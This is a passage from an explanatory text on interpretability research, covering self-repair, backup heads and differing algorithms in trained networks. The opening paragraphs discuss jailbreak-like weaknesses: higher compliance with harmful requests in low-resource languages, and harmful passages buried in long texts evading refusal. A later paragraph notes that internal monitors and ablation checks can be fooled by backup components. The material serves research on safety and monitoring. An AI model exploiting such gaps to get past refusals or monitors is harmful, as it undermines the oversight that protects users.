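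Ivanova's low Silhouette scores suggest poor understanding, but they come from a single layer, and the signal for Bashkir was strongest in a later one. She also found that compliance is higher in languages with fewer resources, but this doesn't show whether the cause is poor understanding or too little safety training, because a language with little text on the internet is likely to be rare in both general training and safety training.

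In *LongGuard*, detection of a harmful passage fell by 18 points when the passage was repeated in a 32,000-word text and by 51 points when it was buried in one. Because the texts were the same length, this gap is evidence against a simple lack of long training examples as the cause. But buried passages may also be rarer in training than repeated ones, so a test on chat models would have to change one thing at a time. If the signal from the harmful request is too diluted, sharpening attention without any training should restore refusals. If the model never learned to refuse in long texts, safety training on such texts should restore refusals without increasing attention to the request. Researchers would also have to test the newly trained model on harmless requests, because a model can refuse more harmful requests just by lowering its threshold for everything.

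## Why can parts of a network be removed without changing its output?

When removing the refusal direction from a chat model stops it from refusing, researchers learn that refusal depended on that direction. A removal that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss. This compensation, called *self-repair*, is common in language models. It is an example of different mechanisms behaving the same, since the intact and damaged networks compute the same output in different ways.

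### Choosing between two names

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that performs this task. They scored the model by the right name's logit minus the other name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

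The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main part works in three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the *name mover heads* attend less to John. The name movers therefore attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Three heads do most of the copying. Two others, the negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

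Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads were now copying the right name, and the researchers used the term *backup name mover heads* for the eight that contributed most. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had attended mostly to John. After the ablation, the negative name movers subtracted less from the right name, and one added to it.

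Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zeros in place of averages. On their sentences, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%), while the combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise kept the answer right, they ablated the name movers again but held the backup heads at their values in the intact model. The difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of what the backup heads had gained, presumably because other components compensate when the backup heads can't. The original list of eight is also incomplete. When Gong and colleagues chose eight heads by their own method and held those fixed instead, this lowered the difference by 0.90.

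All these results come from sentences built on a few templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on changed versions of them.

### Direct and total effects

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, a token's logit is also a sum. Leaving out constants,

$$\text{logit} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{S},$$

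where $c_i$ measures how far the output of component $i$ points in the token's direction, and $S$ is the length of the residual stream, by which the final normalisation divides. The *direct effect* of component $i$ is its own term, $c_i/S$. Its *total effect* is the amount by which the logit falls when an experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it react.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the direct and total effects of every layer in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The measurements used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on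 it.

This was partly because later attention layers contributed more than before. For example, when the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 made up for some of the loss. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

The other part of the compensation involved late feed-forward layers. In the intact model, these tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, removing some of what the attention layers added. After an ablation there was less to remove, and they lowered the logit less. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two kinds of compensation for an attention layer with a direct effect of 1.

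| | Attention layer | Later layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Erasure, attention layer ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, attention layer ablated | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both cases the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.3, but for different reasons. With erasure, the attention layer added only 0.3 to the final logit once the later layer had responded to it. With a backup, the attention layer supplied the whole logit, so the ablation makes it look less than a third as important as it was.

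The two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. For the earlier of these layers, much of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from feed-forward layers erasing less than usual.

### Components that subtract

Attention heads can also suppress what earlier layers predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's logit, which keeps the model from being too confident when it copies. If an experimenter ablates the head that does the copying, there is no longer a prediction to suppress, so the negative head stops lowering the logit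 and partly makes up for the loss. Copy suppression explained 39% of this self-repair in one narrow task.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair on ordinary text rather than only on such tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 7B, using a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the drop in the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

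Many heads in the later layers had some self-repair, but it was rarely complete, and the amount for the same head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of the self-repair.

A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. The researchers ablated one head in Llama 7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons of its last feed-forward layer, on the tokens where the head mattered most. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In all four models they examined, the neuron that repaired most typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. Which neurons took part depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among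 the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some toward repair and some against it, so the few large changes don't fully describe the repair.

### Repair by division

The final normalisation can repair a loss even when no head or neuron does anything differently. Suppose one component contributes 2 to the right token's logit and all the others together contribute 6, for a total of 8. Ablating the first component takes away the 2, and it also shortens the residual stream from, say, 10 to 9. The model now divides by 9 instead of 10, so the remaining contributions grow to

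$$6 \times \frac{10}{9} = 6.67.$$

The logit falls by 1.33 instead of 2, which means that a third of the loss is repaired. In general, if the length changes from $S$ to $S'$ and the component's direct effect changes by $\Delta DE$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

With the numbers above, that is $0.89 - 2.22 = -1.33$.

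Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, because the components' outputs tend to point in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

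Normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. Rushing and Nanda present this as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

The figure is also a poor guide to which token the model will choose, because normalisation rescales the logits of all tokens, including the wrong ones. Suppose a rival token in the example has a logit of 5, none of it from the ablated component. The right token leads by 3 at first. Without rescaling, the ablation would reduce the lead to 1. With rescaling, the logits are 6.67 and 5.56, so the lead is 1.11. Normalisation has repaired a third of the loss in the logit but only about 6% of the loss in the lead. If the rival had been ahead after the ablation, rescaling would have increased its lead.

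Studies that measure the gap between two answers find a smaller role for normalisation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL on the task with two names, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the logit difference. Other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 of that 0.97, and weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

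### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. In each model they ablated the heads that copy the right name until the lost contributions totalled 0.5. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the other components restored about 0.55, so the damaged model favoured the right name slightly more than the intact model did. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing at the output.

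The main reason for the difference was copy suppression. In the smallest model, the suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1, and they lowered it by less once there was less to suppress. In the largest model they lower it by only 0.2, so there was little suppression to lose. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models need more suppression because their middle layers overshoot. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the output. Overshoot and suppression also tended to develop together during training, although nobody has shown that one causes the other.

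The largest model still had backup heads. When the researchers damaged it and held its main backup heads at their normal values, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. But the combined change in all the other heads restored very little. Some heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled most of the gain.

These differences matter for people who shrink models to make them cheaper to run, often by quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits. In the smallest model, 55% of the contribution that these heads lost was missing from the output, compared with 91% in the largest. A large model may therefore not tolerate such rounding even if a small one does.

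### Why would a network have backups?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout. Unless backups help during training in some such way, they look like a waste of parameters, since nobody ablates heads while a model is in normal use.

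Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream holds a prediction of the next token, and each layer improves it. Several heads can copy a name. The earliest one to receive the signal that a name is needed copies it, and its output indicates to later heads that the task is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head copies the name instead.

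Some evidence supports this. On ordinary text, GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also started copying names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Some heads contribute less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as expected if that output signals a finished task. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of one GPT-2 medium head to its input, the head's direct effect shrank.

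The hypothesis can't explain every case. Rushing and Nanda mention that self-repair seems absent in heads that attend to the previous token and in induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, though they didn't test this systematically. The hypothesis also fits poorly with circuits in which one group of heads prepares information that another group needs, as in the first two steps of the name circuit.

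### Is it an artefact of ablation?

Ablation may put a network in a state that no input could produce, and training never corrected what the network does in such a state. Its reaction to an ablation might therefore reveal nothing about how it works without interference. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection. They at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but then found that part of the effect was just division by a smaller number.

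The objection is strongest against ablation with zeros, which can greatly change the length of the residual stream vector. Wang and colleagues instead used averages from similar sentences, and McGrath and colleagues used values from other prompts. These values are more ordinary, but the combination is still artificial because one part of the network responds to one sentence while the rest responds to another.

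Backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, and not to the same amount of damage elsewhere. If they were reacting erratically to an unnatural state, it shouldn't matter much which heads the experimenter removes. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranking heads by how much more they mattered in the second case. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead, the figure was 40%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

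Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more general reply, which is that the compensating parts are active all along. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers moved them in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step $\lambda$, they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

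$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the intact network, $\lambda = 0$ is the halfway point, where the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and $\lambda = -1$ is a complete swap. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump.

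The core neurons could influence 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two steps in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the true-or-false task.

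This answers much of the objection, since the straight line appears even when the core neurons stay between the values they take on two real statements. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ablation reduces a signal that the compensating components were already responding to, rather than recruiting new components. But the response levelled off when the researchers pushed the core neurons past a complete swap, and they note that other smooth curves might fit even between the two values. Apart from the name circuit, they tested only one task.

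Networks can also compensate for damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only correct sequences. When they replaced some of the numbers, the networks often still continued the sequence correctly. To locate the repair, they patched in values from the correct sequence, one position at a time. In the first layer of a ten-layer network, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the output almost all the effect came from patching the position that predicts the next number. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift when they damaged ordinary questions.

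In the small networks, Garg and Beck also ablated heads in one layer at a time, up to all eight. Averaged over the layers, accuracy on damaged sequences changed little, so the recovery didn't depend on any one layer's heads. They describe recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A sequence with one wrong number usually still contains enough information to determine the next number, so the network may succeed because the input is redundant, without any backup components.

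Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, is a more direct example of internal damage outside the laboratory, because many people run quantised models. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation under quantisation, although they only simulated the rounding.

The objection still limits what an ablation can establish. An ablation shows what the rest of the network can do without a component, but not whether the intact network gets its answer from that component on a given input. Using the 5% drop in GPT-2 small to judge this would be very misleading.

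### What a null result leaves open

If a network outputs the larger of two values, $p = 2$ and $b = 1$, and computes a third value, $n = 1$, that it never uses, then removing or slightly changing either $b$ or $n$ alone doesn't affect the output. But $b$ is a backup for $p$. When $p$ is missing, the output is 1 with $b$ and 0 without it, while $n$ still has no effect. Gong and colleagues proved more generally that a score based on a component's value, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone can be identical for a backup and for a component that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, the best such method ranked a backup head above another head only 67% of the time.

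The same difficulty can make an experimenter miss a component that the network is using. If $p$ and $b$ were both 2, removing either one alone would change nothing, and an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither.

Activation patching has this problem when used in one direction and the opposite problem when used in the other. An experimenter can damage one component in a run where the model gives the right answer, or restore one component in a run on an altered input. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the effect of damaging a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an *interaction*, which depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The simplest cases have two components, A and B, and an output of 1 or 0.

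| Rule for an output of 1 | Effect of damaging A | Effect of restoring A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both A and B are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Backup heads resemble the first row, since a negative interaction hides their importance when an experimenter damages them one at a time. The heads that detect the repeated name resemble the second row, since they seem unimportant when an experimenter restores them one at a time, because they have an effect only if other heads use their output. The two tests can rank heads very differently. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.15.

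Ablating components in groups reveals some effects that single ablations miss. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But the effects of group ablations are also hard to predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

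Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether a circuit is complete. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare how well the two perform. If the model does much better, it must contain useful parts that the circuit lacks. Testing every subset of heads is impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers searched for the worst cases instead and found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so their circuit was still incomplete even with the backup heads included.

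An ablation that doesn't change the output is more informative if the experimenter also measures the component's direct effect and repeats the ablation with later components held at their normal values. If the output still doesn't change, compensation by those later components can't be the reason. The result applies only to the tested inputs, since a component that makes no difference on familiar inputs may matter on unfamiliar ones.

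Rushing and Nanda think that researchers can mostly still find circuits despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. It is harder to show that a model does *not* use a component. If a safety researcher ablates the part of a model suspected of producing some harmful behaviour and the behaviour continues, the part may be irrelevant, or it may have a backup. An alarm of the kind that ARC proposes could also go off when the backup heads correctly produced "Mary", if it had learned to treat activity in the three name movers as normal.

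## Can separately trained networks give the same answers by different methods?

GPT-2 small copies a name in another way when an experimenter ablates its name mover heads. Undamaged networks from separate training runs can also reach the same answers by different methods. Each run starts from random weights, and training mainly rewards right answers, regardless of the steps that produce them. Researchers have compared these methods on three simple tasks: adding numbers that wrap around as on a clock, tracking shuffled objects, and matching brackets. On all three tasks, the networks scored almost perfectly on inputs like those in training, but only the addition networks give the same answers on every possible input.

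### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles, much like the dials in Llama-3.1-8B. A number $a$ becomes the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59,$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing. An ordinary clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 59 and $k = 1$, so each hour takes up 30 degrees, and 8 + 6 = 2.

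The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, which makes 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, where 2 is. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb.$$

Attention can supply the products, because an attention head multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Its attention layer can only add or average the two points, and it learned a method that the researchers named the *pizza* algorithm. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle:

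$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

For 8 and 6, this midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. For 12 and 2, which also add up to 2, it lies towards 1 o'clock, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and each other answer has its own line. The network has to find the line while ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, so the network can double the midpoint's angle and recover the sum.

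The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour face, the clock score for the right answer is always 0.13 higher than the scores for the numbers next to it. For the pizza score, the difference is 0.12 for 8 + 6, 0.03 for 1 + 6 and zero for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8 even though those numbers have a different sum.

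With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but many pairs nearly are. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4%, while the clock network got every sum right.

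Both complete networks answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums correctly, so they agree on every possible input. They still differ in how far the right answer's score exceeds the others and in how they respond to damage. Compressing both by removing circles would make their answers differ.

### One scheme or two?

Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that their two networks worked differently. For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. They also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles. The others reached perfect accuracy in ways the researchers left for later study.

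Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares that method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same spacing favours some candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to 59, which is prime, so the networks can only approximate it. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of different spacings should grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and it did in clock networks, pizza networks and networks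 without attention.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original trained networks and examined the inputs to the first feed-forward layer. In both the clock and the pizza network, these inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle a pure clock would give. They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distributions for constant and ordinary attention were 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 away from the distribution for a network that receives the two numbers side by side without adding their vectors. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

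The small difference between the two attention designs was still statistically significant, and the difference was large on one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures. That measure tests whether the two input numbers influence the output in the same way. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also respond to a term that depends on the sum of the two numbers, as a clock would require. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak source of the multiplication that the clock needs. The field hasn't settled on its wording either. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, still cites the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms.

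Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a description of the method should be. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can search a network of links in the same order while storing the links differently, and most people would say that they use the same algorithm. A less detailed description is enough to predict a neural network's answers to sums, because the answers are always right. But predicting which sums will fail when the network loses a circle requires a more detailed description.

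### Tracking shuffled objects

The next task can have inputs of any length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to follow three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and give the current order after each one. Every training sequence had 100 rearrangements.

One method merges neighbouring steps. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Going one step at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The first pair of swaps moves the front cup to the back, and so does the second pair. Doing that twice also turns ABC into CAB. Grouping the steps differently doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same, so a network can merge many pairs at once. As in pointer doubling, the number of steps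 each position covers doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 128 steps.

The other method starts with *parity*. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The example above has four swaps, an even number, so the cups can only be in three of the six possible orders: ABC, BCA or CAB. Parity is easy to compute because the network only has to count the odd rearrangements, without tracking the order in which they happen. It then uses merging to find which of the remaining cup orders is correct.

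To tell the methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then patched in internal values from the original sequence to replace the new ones at every position up to a chosen point. In merging models, the part they had to patch to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In parity-first models, patching the middle layers recovered some information about the order but not its parity. A probe on an early layer of a parity-first model with three objects gave the right order a probability of about one third, as expected if the probe could detect only the parity. Parity-first models also had attention heads that attended almost only to odd rearrangements, while merging models had none. Li, Guo and Andreas note that this evidence is consistent with the two methods but doesn't prove that the models use them, and that the full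 mechanism is probably more complicated.

Which method a model learned was partly a matter of chance. Sometimes two models learned different methods when only the order of their training examples differed. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between merging and the parity-first method. Pythia models tended to learn merging if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity-first method if they had not.

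Models of both types were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In merging models, this length was the same for the order and its parity. In parity-first models, it was shorter for the order, so at lengths in between they gave wrong orders with the right parity. Merging models were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

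Parity can stay reliable for much longer than the exact state. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a training run in which the exact state was reliable for only the first 8 positions and the parity for the first 90. But losing both at the same position doesn't show that a method is robust, since both failed at position 8 in another run, which started from a pretrained model.

A test on short sequences can miss the difference. Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that grew in stages from 10 to 100 steps. After the 25-step stage, all five were perfect at that length. On 50-step sequences, the two merging models still did well, but the three parity-first models did not.

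### Enough layers, but still a limit

A lack of layers can't explain why the merging models' accuracy dropped near 100 steps. Pythia-160M, which Li, Guo and Andreas used for most of their tests, has 12 layers, so merging in pairs could in principle cover $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ steps.

A likely reason is that training never exercised the longer merges. A network trained on sequences of 100 steps never has to combine two blocks of 100 steps each, so training doesn't correct how it would combine them. Unfamiliar positions may add to the problem, but they are probably not the whole explanation, because many of these models had already trained on longer texts. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests a more basic cause, finding that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, on this task and others. If so, a model merges neighbouring steps at each trained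 length but has no general procedure it could extend to longer ones.

A different architecture can do much better on some versions of the task. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports tests of whether transformers can give the final order of five objects after 256 swaps. According to *PAR* (2026), the usual protocol for this test trains on at most 32 moves. An ordinary transformer was right 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders. A transformer that also carries information forward from step to step was right 97.3% of the time. But when the moves could be any rearrangement, not just swaps, both designs were close to guessing.

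These methods may also be specific to such exercises. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested language models on ordinary-language descriptions in which objects change state several times. The models collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than building up the state step by step.

### Counting or nesting?

In the permutation task, both methods would be correct at every length if a network carried them out perfectly, but in the bracket task the two methods give different answers on some strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. The strings to accept were properly nested, and the strings to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit these examples perfectly. A network can check that the numbers are equal, or it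 can check that every opening bracket pairs with a later closing one, with no brackets left over.

The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in an order that prevents them from pairing up correctly. The table shows how three rules classify two strings of the kinds used in training and two new ones.

| Rule | `(())` | `(()` | `())(` (new) | `))((` (new) |
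|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Nesting | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| First symbol | accept | accept (wrong) | accept | reject |

The networks divided into groups that roughly followed these rules. On the new strings, 66 of the 270 followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, and those with two layers tended towards it most. Those with three layers varied greatly, even when they differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples.

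The first-symbol rule accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket. It would wrongly accept half of the training strings that should be rejected, so a network that always used it could not reach 99% accuracy. Yet 18 one-layer networks reached 99% on familiar strings and followed this rule on the new ones. They must also contain another method that normally overrides it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, since many one-layer networks seemed to use it for a time. All 18 were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer needed.

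Counting and nesting are like plus and quus in Kripke's puzzle, except that both rules are simple and actual networks learned each of them. The researchers found a similar split among 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", some tended to move the main verb's "does" to the front, while others tended to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". All 79 models had the same design and made no errors on sentences like those in training, where the two rules give the same question.

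### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could predict a network's rule without seeing it handle the new strings. They looked at what the attention heads do at the end of a familiar string. Reading from left to right, a position is a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, the third bracket is a violation and the other three are not. Some heads clearly separate violations from other positions, and the researchers call these *hierarchical heads*. They come in two main kinds:

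- A *violation-detecting* head attends mostly to the violations.
- A *sign-matching* head attends to the violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise to the remaining positions.

In `())(`, a violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket, and a sign-matching head would attend to the other three. Sign-matching heads were far more common.

Either kind of head was a good sign that a network would follow the nesting rule. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, though about a third of the networks that did so had no such head. A network's depth, width and weight decay gave better predictions than the heads did, but only when the researchers had already seen networks with the same settings. For unseen settings, predictions based on the heads ranked a nesting network above one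 that didn't follow the rule 73% of the time. Predictions based on depth, width and weight decay did so 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. So networks with sign-matching heads tend to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves make them follow it less often. The researchers suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

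This reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by what they do on the new strings. When they classify them by what they do on familiar strings, ablating either kind tends to weaken the nesting rule. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings attend to the violations on new ones. A description of such a head could therefore be accurate for every familiar string and still be wrong about the new ones. The reversal also didn't recur in the language models that form questions. Models with a head that attends to the main auxiliary moved the right word more often, but ablating that head made almost no difference.

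The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but they substantially changed many networks' answers on new strings. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24, so ablating attention on familiar strings would have revealed little about which networks depended on it for new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network make up for the loss on familiar strings, as in self-repair, but do so unreliably on new ones.

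### Agreement on every input, or only on the tested ones

The necessity claim fails for all three tasks, because different methods gave the same answers on the tested inputs. How much that matters depends on how far the agreement extends. Call the set of tested inputs $T$ and the set of all inputs that the networks might receive $X$. Two methods $f$ and $g$ can agree in a weak or a strong sense:

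$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x \in T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x \in X.$$

For the clock and pizza methods, researchers can establish the strong form by trying all 3,481 sums. An alarm triggered by a network switching from one method to the other would therefore be a false alarm, unless someone planned to compress or damage the network. For counting and nesting, only the weak form holds, so an alarm about a switch between them would be a useful warning.

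Merging and parity-first models can give different answers even though their algorithms are equivalent on paper. Both algorithms are correct for sequences of any length, given enough layers, but the trained models agree only up to roughly 100 steps and then fail in different ways. A proof that two algorithms are equivalent therefore wouldn't guarantee that the models give the same answers, unless it also covered how accurately each model carries out its steps.

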